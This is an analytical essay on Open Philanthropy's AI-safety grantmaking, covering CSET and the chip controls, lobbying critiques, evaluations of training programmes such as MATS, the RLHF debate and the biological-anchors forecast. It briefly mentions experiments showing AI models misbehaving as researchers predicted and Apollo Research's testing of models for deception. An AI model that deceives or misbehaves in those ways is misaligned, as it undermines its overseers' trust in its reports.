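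Nobody appears to have published a grant-by-grant review like Sempere's for any later round. In the year to March 2023 alone, the fund made more than 11 times as many grants as Sempere graded. Giving What We Can, a charity that advises donors, did evaluate the fund as a whole in 2023 and decided to rely on it for its recommendations, according to its *Effective Altruism Funds*. The fund has since shut, and EA Funds' *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed* directs donors to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which opened in August 2026.

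## Grants to build AI governance institutions

In December 2020, Luke Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* explained why Open Philanthropy had given large sums to policy institutions without knowing which policies would help. Muehlhauser, who was in charge of these grants, used "AI governance" to mean the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. Some of the grants were a thousand times the size of a typical Long-Term Future Fund grant.

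He began with a success from nuclear policy. When the Soviet Union started to break up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, and some seemed certain to end up with terrorists or hostile states. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the problem. Ash Carter and others wrote a report for it, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the senators introduced a bill, which Carter helped draft, to pay for securing and dismantling the weapons. By 2013 the Nunn-Lugar programme had eliminated about 7,600 warheads.

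Muehlhauser used the case only to show that policy work can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk from technology. The foundations' share of the credit is unclear. In a footnote, he quoted Carter's recollection that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter briefed them. Few people doubted that securing loose warheads would make the world safer, so in that respect the case was easier than AI.

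Muehlhauser often could not tell whether reaching an AI policy goal would do good or harm, a problem he called "sign uncertainty". As with Karnofsky's risky grant, even a modest chance of harm can undo much of the expected benefit. A $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit costs $25,000 per expected unit, and adding a 20% chance of equal harm raises that to $50,000. Open Philanthropy wanted a minimum return on its money, so this uncertainty often ruled a goal out.

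It therefore paid mostly for things that might be useful whichever policies turned out to be best. It funded scholarships, career advice, expert advice for governments, and research into how AI might develop and which goals were worth pursuing. It also backed a few goals it already favoured, such as better ways of ensuring that advanced AI systems are safe. Muehlhauser had no concrete list of goals because his expectations were still changing.

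This approach only postponed the problem of sign uncertainty. A think tank that advises governments eventually has to make recommendations, and its funder has little control over them.

### The founding of CSET

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank on technology and national security. It added $8 million in January 2021 and, that August, another $38.9 million over three years. The total of about $102 million is more than twice what Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI and MIRI together.

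CSET was to track technology in countries that interest American policymakers, write reports and briefings with practical options, and prepare people for important policy jobs. Open Philanthropy argued in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that governments would face growing pressure to act on AI and that their decisions could greatly affect the risks. It worried that American security officials cared too much about technological superiority. A lead over rivals does not prevent accidents, and pursuing one single-mindedly could set off an arms race. Good advice might lead officials to give these dangers more weight.

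The grant relied heavily on CSET's first director, Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy thought his combination of government experience and concern about risky technology was unique, and wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. He left for the White House in March 2021, and five months later Open Philanthropy made the $38.9 million grant. That decision may still have been reasonable, because preparing people for government was one of CSET's purposes and Dewey Murdick, a member of the founding team, had taken over.

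Judged by what Open Philanthropy knew in 2019, the decision to fund CSET looks better prepared than the OpenAI grant two years earlier. Open Philanthropy published a list of ways the grant could fail or do harm, including that it might be too early for anyone to give useful advice and that CSET might bring on premature regulation by drawing attention to AI. The list did not mention that a think tank serving officials who want technological superiority might help them pursue it, a danger that follows from the funder's own argument.

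### Reports, citations and jobs

When CSET announced the larger budget, it had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports. Former staff were working for the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress. The White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and several think tanks had cited its research. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had also cited it, but this is weaker evidence that outsiders valued CSET's work because Matheny was one of the commissioners.

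Sempere, the outside researcher who graded the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, also looked at CSET in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021). He noted its testimony to Congress, its many media appearances and its translations of Chinese policy documents. He thought the work was about what a competent think tank would produce. But he knew little about how research influences American policy, and CSET had no annual review he could build on, so he based his judgment largely on Open Philanthropy's willingness to keep funding it.

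CSET also described its new money as a "vote of confidence" from its main funder. If evaluators trust a grantee because the funder renewed the grant, the renewal cannot also confirm that the funder chose well. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, provided a second opinion. Its report on safeguarding the long-term future named CSET as one of four organisations to support, according to the encyclopedia article *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*.

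### The chip controls

CSET's most visible link to a major policy is to the Biden administration's October 2022 restrictions on chip sales to China. The rules barred American designers such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China and restricted sales of the equipment that makes advanced chips. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* called the move a landmark in relations between the two countries.

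People from CSET were involved at several points. Saif Khan published repeatedly on chip controls at CSET before joining the National Security Council in April 2021. Kevin Wolf, a CSET fellow who had run export controls at the Commerce Department, was calling for a new system of controls in May 2022 (CSET 2022). Alan Estevez, who took charge of export controls that spring, recalled in *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* that Matheny and another White House official, Tarun Chhabra, had breakfast with him soon after he arrived.

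CSET's influence is harder to judge. In the same article, several former officials credited Chhabra's skill and determination with getting the policy through the bureaucracy. Matheny left the White House four months before the announcement. Officials who feared Chinese military power had their own reasons to want controls. CSET probably made the controls more detailed or brought them forward, but nobody has shown that they would not have happened without CSET.

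CSET has claimed some credit for a second policy, the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which put billions of dollars into American chip research and manufacturing. In remarks that CSET republished, Murdick wrote that a few of his analysts had contributed to the change in thinking behind the act.

Both policies may have been good for American security, but Muehlhauser, who investigated the CSET grants, was unsure whether they reduced the risk of an AI catastrophe. In April 2023 he wrote in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* that the chip controls had "both pros and cons", and that they might support later safety rules by keeping the world's chip supply chain from splitting up. He had weakly favoured manufacturing subsidies like those in the CHIPS Act a year earlier, but now thought they probably did slightly more harm than good, partly because they might bring transformative AI sooner.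 He added that more analysis could change his mind again.

The controls have also been easy to bargain over. By August 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was dealing directly with President Trump. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reported that Trump expected Huang to return to discuss selling China a weakened version of Nvidia's next powerful chip.

### The Centre for the Governance of AI

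Open Philanthropy also supported the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began at Oxford University. Muehlhauser cited its research as an example of work that could show which goals were worth pursuing, and GovAI itself as one place where talented newcomers could start.

According to a machine-written summary by Longterm Wiki, GovAI has trained more than 100 researchers through fellowships and received at least $1.8 million from the funder in 2023 and 2024. According to the same summary, GovAI's research influenced American, British and European rules that apply only to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. This influence is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The summary lists 15 to 20 staff, while another observer counted 32 research posts in 2025.

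If GovAI did shape those thresholds, it went beyond its original task of helping the funder decide what to aim for. Its fellowships may matter more in the long run, though many of the fellows might have entered the field anyway.

### How the funder described this period in 2025

Berger and Oehlsen defended the early strategy as a sensible response to uncertainty. They counted disagreement among grantees as a strength, citing two groups they had funded whose papers gave conflicting evidence on whether language models help people make biological weapons.

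Berger and Oehlsen thought the situation had since changed. AI had advanced quickly, the heads of leading companies had publicly acknowledged catastrophic risks, and experiments had begun to show models misbehaving in ways researchers had predicted. The funder now had clearer aims. It supported work to measure what new models can do, develop technical and legal safeguards, and train people who could respond. Berger and Oehlsen also named bills they found valuable, including California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to adopt certain safety practices.

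They also wrote that it was very important for democracies to keep their lead in AI over authoritarian countries. In 2019, Open Philanthropy had worried that officials were too attached to being ahead. These views are compatible, since a country can value its lead and still guard against accidents, but the emphasis had moved towards the position of the officials CSET was supposed to advise.

Their account makes the early grants look like preparation for the later ones. That may be right, but they mentioned no early governance grant that went badly, and the next essay in their series asked other philanthropists to join them.

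### Buying influence in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. According to Sumability's *Silicon Valley Billionaires Fund AI Fellows in Government to Influence Policy*, critics said the funder cared more about speculative dangers than about harms AI was already causing, and that it had close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also gave millions to CSET and the RAND Corporation, whose experts wanted the government to license AI. Ethics specialists worried about fellows drafting legislation. Supporters replied that the fellows supplied technical knowledge the government lacked.

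The complaint resurfaced in April 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) cites government documents showing that Matheny, while at the White House, used a little-known staffing law to hire Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy. Critics saw a conflict of interest because a major investor in Anthropic funded CSET, and Anthropic supported policies that Matheny's recruits promoted.

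Open Philanthropy did set out to gain influence, and it openly listed preparing people for policy jobs among CSET's goals. The suggestion that it did this for Anthropic's benefit is weaker, because CSET predates Anthropic by about two years. The later grants are harder to separate from the company, because Muehlhauser was both in charge of the governance grants and on Anthropic's board. He disclosed the board seat in his 2023 post and said he received no pay or shares for it. The post also listed policy ideas that would affect Anthropic, including a licence requirement for developing the most advanced models, though he stressed that these were his own opinions.

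Muehlhauser answered critics in a November 2024 forum post, *lukeprog's Quick takes*. He wrote that his colleagues spent almost no time advocating for particular policies and that their grantees often disagreed, sometimes supporting nearly opposite ones. These grantees regularly proposed rules that almost every leading AI company opposed. He thought those companies were creating enormous risks and that people should criticise them more.

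This is a good answer to the charge that the funder dictates what its grantees say, but a weaker one to the concern that a few donors decide which groups exist. Oliver Habryka replied that Good Ventures, which supplied most of the money, had little interest in right-of-centre organisations, and that this discouraged anyone who wanted to work with conservatives. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some conservative advocacy. He said other donors had millions of dollars available but too few good projects to fund, which Habryka doubted. If Habryka was right, the funder's network was likely to lose much of its access whenever Republicans took office.

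### Research or advocacy

Other critics thought the funders had sought too little influence. Jason Green-Lowe ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that closed in 2025 after the main AI safety funders declined to fund it. In a series of posts called *An Activist View of AI Governance*, he estimated that the United States had at least three AI governance researchers for every advocate. He had an obvious stake in the issue, and he described the first post as partly a fundraiser.

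He argued that AI companies have strong incentives to release dangerous models and that only political pressure will change them. In his view, research helps by making advocates more effective, so it is worth funding when many advocates can use it, but a small group should spend its time on advocacy instead.

Green-Lowe counted about 203 researchers and 56 advocates. If, as a simplification, results are proportional to the number of researchers multiplied by the number of advocates, the present division gives about 11,400 units. Dividing the same 259 people equally would give about 16,800, nearly 50% more. But this calculation assumes the two groups are interchangeable, and good researchers may be poor lobbyists. Research also stays useful after it is done, so a field may reasonably do most of it early and hire advocates later.

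In his fourth post, *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, Green-Lowe wrote that deep uncertainty about policy is appropriate only at the beginning of a field, and he thought AI governance was past that stage. His main proposal was to require developers to consult someone else, such as an auditor, insurer or regulator, before releasing a billion-dollar model. He argued that anyone who still doubted such rules should name a specific drawback that might outweigh the benefit.

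One of Green-Lowe's readers thought that working through the Biden administration had created lasting Republican opposition to AI safety. Green-Lowe answered that advocates should insist on sponsors from both parties, and that the Republican staff he met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks. Another reader feared that investment would move to countries with lighter rules. Green-Lowe had already argued in the post that AI companies pay very high costs to stay where they are, and he replied that avoiding a large risk of catastrophe would be worth giving up a little American influence.

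His proposal is modest enough that neither objection rules it out. His wider claim that the time for doubt has passed is less convincing, because Muehlhauser had changed his mind about chip subsidies within a year, and advocacy can also succeed for the wrong policy.

In a 2024 post, Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy had spent most of its AI money on developing talent and producing basic knowledge, mainly because it was still unsure how large the risks were, which mattered most and what would reduce them. When it declined to fund the Center for AI Policy, it told Green-Lowe that it set an especially high bar for lobbying organisations, partly because of their less favourable tax treatment, and that it doubted the group's political skill. Green-Lowe questioned the grantmakers' political experience and their informal way of judging applications.

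A later essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, supports his view. Civil-society groups and others sent 1,534 written submissions to a United Nations discussion on AI, and fewer than 1% explicitly mentioned risks to humanity's survival. In 2023, the industry had seven times as many meetings on AI with the European Commission as civil society did. These figures show that few people were making the argument to officials, but they don't show that officials would have acted on it.

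CSET was mainly a research institution, but several of its people later made or promoted policy from inside the government, which complicates the choice between research and advocacy. A funder that had paid only for lobbyists in 2019 would probably have had fewer allies in government in 2021. But those allies had their effect by persuading other officials, which is closer to what Green-Lowe wanted than to writing reports.

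### From influence to lower risk

CSET's reports, citations and former staff show that it became influential, but not whether its influence reduced risk. Placing more people in the White House would make its effect larger, whether good or bad. Suppose CSET raised the probability of the chip controls by 10 percentage points. If the controls reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point, CSET reduced it by 0.1 points, which would be extraordinary value for $102 million. If the controls raised that chance by one point, perhaps by making competition with China more dangerous, CSET raised it by 0.1 points.

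In 2020, Muehlhauser listed work that he suspected had improved the odds of a good outcome, including Khan's analysis of the chip supply chain. He presumed that each piece had helped only slightly, and he usually saw some chance that it had done harm.

Open Philanthropy created CSET partly because it thought security officials paid too little attention to accidents and arms races. Interviewing a sample of these officials in 2019 and again a few years later would have tested that reasoning more directly than counting citations does, though a change in their views would not have proved that the risk fell. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published anything like this.

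## Grants to train and recruit AI safety researchers

A funder that is unsure which policies or research will help can still pay for more people to work on the problem. These grants support student groups, career advice, conferences and fellowships. Coefficient Giving's team for such grants gave more than $150 million in 2025. Asya Bergal, who works on that team and used to chair the Long-Term Future Fund, sets out the basic argument in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. Someone who spends a few months persuading an equally talented friend to enter the field adds the rest of the friend's career, instead of the few months of research they could have done themselves.

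The argument fails if the friend would have entered the field anyway, or if the friend's work does harm. Funders have mostly investigated the first possibility, usually by asking people how they got into the field.

### Asking people what influenced them

Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* describes a survey of 217 people that Open Philanthropy ran in late 2020. Open Philanthropy invited people whom its staff or advisers knew and expected to do a great deal of good, most of them involved in longtermist work. Respondents first named the four things in their lives that had most increased the good they expected to do. They then saw a list of 34 organisations, writers and discussion groups, and rated how much each had helped or hindered them. Open Philanthropy converted these ratings into points, from −10 for "hindered a lot" to +10 for "helped a lot".

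The careers charity 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, student groups, and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer all scored well under every method staff used to count the answers. About half of the answers to the open question concerned effective altruism or related ideas. The others included a supportive family and a naturally altruistic character.

Before the survey, staff had thought it plausible that a few efforts had over 100 times the effect of the others. In the ratings, the top influences received about 40 times as many points as the lowest, and none received more than 10% of the total. Recruitment may therefore depend less on rare, very large successes than Karnofsky's historical examples suggest. But the scale made big differences hard to detect, because a programme that changed the course of someone's life could earn only ten times as many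 points from that person as one that had helped slightly.

The survey also collected mostly success stories, as Rose acknowledged. A student group that attracted ten people and put off twenty would look as good as one that attracted ten and put off nobody, because the twenty would never have been invited to take the survey.

Respondents' memory also affected the results. Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents worked from the list, but 13th or 15th when they answered without it. It advised readers to mostly ignore its own ranking, since respondents knew who was asking and may have credited it for other groups it funded. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth contradicted themselves by naming one organisation or author among their four main influences, then ranking a different one above it once they saw the list.

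Staff also weighted each respondent by a rough guess at how much good that person's career would do. OpenAI scored much higher with the weights than without them, because its employees tended to receive high weights and to credit their employer. A critic who thinks work at OpenAI did harm would give some of those people negative weights, and the survey could not resolve that disagreement.

A second round in 2023 had 329 respondents. When asked for their four main influences, 60% named, without prompting, a programme or organisation that Open Philanthropy was funding. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named the effective altruism movement's conferences. Most of the effects dated from 2020 to 2022. Bergal warned that her team had found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do this sort of recruiting. People found through a programme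 are likely to mention it, so the 60% is probably too high for the field as a whole, but it does show that many people who now work on AI risk remember a funded programme as a main influence.

### Following the participants

Looking up what participants did afterwards avoids some of these problems. Holton and Yagudin, of the consultancy Arb Research, did this in January 2024 for AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into teams for a research project lasting a few weeks. The camp's organisers commissioned the study, and Arb's directors had attended the camp.

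A survey drew only 24 replies, from about 10% of all past participants, so Holton and Yagudin also traced 101 people from three earlier camps, including any who had since lost interest. Of these, 21 first published on AI after the camp, not counting the camp project and its follow-ups. Excluding those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field left eight people who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

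An estimated 5 to 10% of the camp's participants became researchers who would not otherwise have done so. With about 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each new researcher cost between $6,000 and $60,000. On these figures, the camp looks inexpensive compared with the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, which paid people about $53,000 a year to study their way into the field.

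The result is sensitive to the conversion rate, however. Four survey respondents said the camp had been pivotal. If nobody who ignored the survey would have said the same, the rate is 4 out of 249, or 1.6%, and the cost per researcher rises to between $37,500 and $187,500. The eight people in the main estimate might also have changed direction without the camp. Holton and Yagudin pointed out that it attracts people already interested in AI safety.

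MATS, formerly SERI MATS, is a larger and more selective programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers for about 12 weeks. It has trained more than 500 people. MATS says that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 now work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded organisations in the field.

In MATS's 2024 alumni study, 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure combines two different answers, and someone who said "possibly" may think it quite likely that the paper would have appeared anyway. About 24%, possibly including some of the same people, said MATS had brought publication forward by at least a month.

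A newer survey of MATS alumni, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. According to an unsigned analysis, 32 credited the programme with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their CV and 24 with professional connections. The analyst regarded the survey as an upper bound on what MATS achieves, since engaged and successful alumni are the most likely to reply. The analysis is somewhat careless, as its written summary ranks skills below connections though its table shows the reverse.

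When a grant improves someone's CV, it helps that person beat other applicants. If the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good, the field has gained very little.

### People who would have succeeded anyway

*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) reviewed how 17 programmes, including MATS and AI Safety Camp, measure their own results. Thomas-Walters is an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety. None of the 17 had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part, and only two gave the response rate of the survey behind their claims. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses and has raised $35 million, said that 25% of its graduates found "impactful roles" within six months but did not define the term. AI Safety Camp, one of the programmes with the least money, was the only one to have commissioned an outside assessment and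 published it in full.

A comparison group matters most for programmes that are hard to get into. Thomas-Walters noted that 30% of MATS alumni in the 2024 study would have taken part without a stipend, and people that keen might well have found another way into the field. MATS reports that 80% of its fellows later work in AI safety. Nobody has published the figure for its best rejected applicants, but if it were, say, 60%, the programme would add about 20 researchers for every 100 fellows. According to MATS, each fellow receives a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 computing budget, so 100 fellows cost at least $2.7 million. That comes to about $34,000 for each alumnus in the field, but $135,000 for each researcher added.

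Estimating whether a training programme leads people into AI safety work would take fairly little effort. Thomas-Walters proposed taking old application scores, picking the people just above and just below the cut-off, and looking up who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months later. This works if the two groups were about equally promising when they applied, which seems likely. MATS made about 120 offers from about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 (MATS 2026). In three earlier cohorts, applicants' submissions explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, so the last person admitted may have been no better than the first person rejected.

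Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, replied that the programme mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety jobs sooner. Thomas-Walters answered that this makes the comparison easier, because time to a first job is simple to measure. Kidd also resisted another commenter's suggestion that MATS admit one cohort partly by lottery. He objected that advanced AI was only a few years away, the mentors were volunteers who insisted on choosing their own fellows, and results would take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are reasonable objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to looking up what happened to people who applied years ago.

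Someone who had worked with another programme, ML4Good, raised a better objection. He said ML4Good runs mostly for the three best participants in a group of 15, and that comparing applicants near the cut-off reveals nothing about them. Thomas-Walters thought the best applicants were also the most likely to succeed without help. Even so, bringing an exceptional researcher into the field six months earlier could be worth more than adding an average one, so her study would not settle whether a programme should exist. It would be more useful for deciding whether to admit 70 people instead of 60.

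Kidd said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS in detail several times but had not shared any of these investigations publicly. The funder may therefore have better evidence than outsiders. ML4Good published its own impact assessment the day before it commented on the audit, and said the audit had prompted it to publish the assessment.

### Several programmes, one researcher

Rejected applicants often try elsewhere, which complicates even a good comparison between them and accepted applicants. If half of the people MATS turns down join another fellowship, the comparison partly measures MATS against other fellowships. Of 647 alumni and current fellows of nine programmes, 139 (about one in five) had done at least one other fellowship.

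Success stories overlap in the same way. Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He told Bergal that Apollo "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS", but also credited a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, early acquaintances who took AI safety seriously, advisers in the San Francisco Bay Area and the philanthropists who supplied his starting capital. MATS names Apollo in its recruitment notices. AI Safety Camp's organisers count two Apollo founders and four Apollo employees among their alumni. These claims may all be true, but a funder that adds them up will count Apollo several times.

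Suppose a funder gives $1 million each to a student group, a careers service and a fellowship, and the same 30 people pass through all three and become researchers. What each programme achieved depends on whether the 30 needed all of them:

| | They needed all three | Any one would have been enough |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers lost if one programme closes | 30 | 0 |
| Sum of the three programmes' separate effects | 90 | 0 |
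| Researchers lost if all three close | 30 | 30 |
| True cost per researcher | $100,000 | $100,000 |

In the first case, each programme can truthfully say that it produced 30 researchers for $1 million. A funder that adds these claims together will count 90 researchers at about $33,000 each, when it has 30 at $100,000 each. In the second case, each programme looks useless when assessed alone, but a funder that closed all three for that reason would lose all 30 researchers.

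Dividing the credit keeps the total at 30 researchers. Open Philanthropy did this in 2020. When a respondent named 80,000 Hours' coaching, for example, it gave half the credit to 80,000 Hours and half to the adviser. But an equal split gives each programme ten researchers in both cases, so the funder cannot learn from it what would happen if one of them closed. Such overlap is common. In the 2022 user survey by 80,000 Hours, 59% of respondents said that the Centre for Effective Altruism had also influenced their career plans.

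### Did the field help the companies it feared?

All of these studies count a new AI safety researcher as a benefit. Critics object that the field has supplied the leading AI companies with skilled people and useful methods, and so hastened the danger it was meant to prevent. The 2017 grant, which drew people to OpenAI, is one example, but the objection also applies to the training programmes.

Few alumni seem to have gone directly into work on making AI more capable. In a rough count of alumni from nine fellowships, about 30 people, or 4.5%, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams.

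Whether 4.5% is small depends on how many safety researchers the programmes actually added. If a programme added 80 safety researchers for every 4.5 people in such jobs, it would do harm overall only if each of those 4.5 did more than about 18 times as much harm as a safety researcher does good. If it added only 20 of the 80, as in the example above, but was responsible for all 4.5 of the others, the threshold falls to about four times, which one talented engineer on a major training run might well exceed.

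The count also classes everyone on a safety team as a good outcome, although a safety team's methods can make a product more attractive. The most disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Christiano worked on at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 as a step towards aligning more powerful systems. One model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and developers then train another to produce answers that the first model rates highly. OpenAI used the method to train ChatGPT in 2022.

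Christiano (2023) defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, two months after ChatGPT came out. He wrote that before 2017, most researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on costly human judgments, so they had little interest in what to do when people can't judge an answer well. Having a basic method that worked made it possible to study how it fails. Several more ambitious proposals also build on it, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

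He thought the downside had been small. His "wild" guess was that his work on human feedback and early language models had put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI in those years, though not among the top ten. He estimated the acceleration at a few tenths of a percent. At 0.3%, that is roughly four days over four years. He argued that other people would have developed the method once it became commercially important, and that holding it back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, with faster and more abrupt progress once they noticed.

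In the most detailed reply, Oliver Habryka argued that human feedback was nearly the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that the only other leading laboratory to have set up the same kind of training was Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. He said ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and put ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He complained that defenders of this research used to say it would probably not happen without them, but now said somebody else would have done it.

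Christiano answered that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because OpenAI had trained it as a conversational assistant and made it easy for many people to use, and because the public had not noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He thought training it on good sample conversations would have worked nearly as well. The evidence was mixed. He had seen comparisons of two OpenAI models, one trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and one with a simpler substitute, in which RLHF brought real but modest gains. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so aggressively in February 2023 that he considered it commercially unviable. One outsider guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

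Christiano's and Habryka's estimates of the damage were closer than their rhetoric suggested. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to human feedback, which implies at least four to eight weeks for the method. Christiano's estimate of a few days covered only his own contribution, so it is not directly comparable with Habryka's figure for the method.

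How much a lost week matters also depends on when it falls. Christiano noted that few people were working to reduce the risk in 2018. If ChatGPT made everyone take notice a week earlier and AI then advanced at the same speed as before, the field lost one of those early weeks. If ChatGPT instead set off a race that made AI advance faster afterwards, as Habryka feared, the field lost time later, when many more people were doing useful work.

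Another commenter argued that Christiano's work either made no difference, because companies would have developed the method anyway, or did harm, because they would not have. Christiano replied that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner, and that a harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This answers the argument, but it means the benefits, like the harms, depend on having the method earlier. That was worthwhile only if alignment researchers used the extra time for something.

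Christiano had expected the more ambitious follow-up methods to start working on fairly small language models, but he underestimated the size needed by about two orders of magnitude. Most of the follow-up work did not do well even with GPT-3. Alignment researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop the basic method and spent the intervening years on something else. He called this the most compelling argument against the value of his work, though he still thought the work had been good overall.

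He thought the main argument for actual harm was that safety-minded people had helped to train language models in the first place. This criticism concerns where people went to work, and Open Philanthropy had wanted safety researchers to join the leading laboratories.

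## The AI timelines behind the funding

Nobody can yet measure how much risk any of these grants removed, but some of the forecasts behind them can already be checked. A forecast gives a quantity and a date, and scoring it doesn't require guessing what would have happened without the grant. Even a forecast for 2050 usually depends on smaller predictions, such as how fast spending on computing will grow, and some of those can be checked within a few years.

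Open Philanthropy published several forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, accused the funder of letting bad forecasts determine its funding. Whether he is right depends on how good the forecasts were and on how much the grantmakers relied on them.

### At least 10% by 2036

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 10%. Open Philanthropy says it began funding work on AI risk partly because it thought AI could be transformative. Karnofsky wrote that without this belief, AI would probably still have been a focus area, but a lower priority. The advisers he had talked to most were friends and fairly junior researchers, and he warned that they were not a representative sample.

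An estimate of "at least 10%" is hard to prove wrong. Suppose one forecaster gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2036 and another gives it 50%. If it has not arrived by then, the result favours the first forecaster by a factor of only 1.8, because the first gave that outcome 90% and the second gave it 50%. If it has arrived, the result favours the second by a factor of five.

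For now, people mostly judge the estimate against later forecasts. Berger and Oehlsen recalled that it had felt very bold in 2016, and thought that some of the funder's early views now looked accurate or even conservative. When they wrote, the median forecast for AGI on the forecasting site Metaculus was June 2033. That suggests 10% was not too high, but the critics complain that it was too low. In November 2021, after GPT-3, Karnofsky still gave "at least 10%" for 2036, along with 50% for 2060 and two in three for 2100, though he said he could sympathise with someone who said 40% or 50% for 2036. By December 2025 he thought transformative AI more likely than not by about 2031.

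### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, an Open Philanthropy researcher, produced a much more detailed forecast in 2020. She defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times faster, at 20% to 30% a year. Her method, which the blogger Scott Alexander described in *Biological Anchors*, compares the computing power such software might need with what developers will be able to afford:

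1. Estimate how much computation the human brain does.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a comparable AI system with the methods of 2020.
3. Reduce that figure for each later year, because researchers keep finding more efficient methods.
4. Forecast how much computation the largest developers can buy each year, given falling prices and rising budgets.
5. Find the year in which they can buy enough.

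The second step was the most speculative, so Cotra tried several comparisons with biology. One started from the computation a human brain does in a lifetime, another from the size of the human genome, and a third from all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. Extracts from her report in the LessWrong discussion of Yudkowsky's post give central estimates from about 10^28 to 10^41 calculations, whereas GPT-3 needed about 10^23. Cotra weighted the comparisons by how plausible she found them, and her combined forecast gave even odds of transformative AI by about 2050.

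### Checking the forecast part by part

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compared Cotra's inputs with what happened over the next five years. He used a review by John Crox, who drew on data from the research group Epoch AI. Crox was assessing a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, but most of his criticisms also apply to Cotra's. The yearly growth rates look like this, with the first forecast figure worked out from the other two:

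| | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in the largest training runs | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of training methods | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Both combined | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. She did not allow for longer training runs. Her biggest mistake was about efficiency, and correcting that number alone would have made her combined rate 8.3 times a year.

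Differences in the yearly growth rate of effective computing power add up over decades. At 3.6 times a year, a tenfold increase takes 1.8 years, and at 10.7 times a year it takes slightly less than one. A developer who needed a trillion times more effective computing power than in 2020 would wait about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the model gave a date of 2030.

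Cotra based her efficiency figure mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every 16 months, a gain of nearly 1.7 times a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because nobody could yet work on that goal directly. Even without this adjustment, her estimate would have been well below the true rate. The study's image task was easy, and later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks.

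Cotra could not have known about that research in 2020, but she knew that her evidence was thin. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other main part of the model, and the blogger Nostalgebraist pointed this out in his critique of the report. In a separate critique, with two more years of data, Marius Hobbhahn argued that efficiency would improve faster than she had assumed and that she should have given important inputs ranges instead of fixed numbers. This second criticism is more serious, because a forecaster who has barely studied an important input should be very unsure of the final date, but Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

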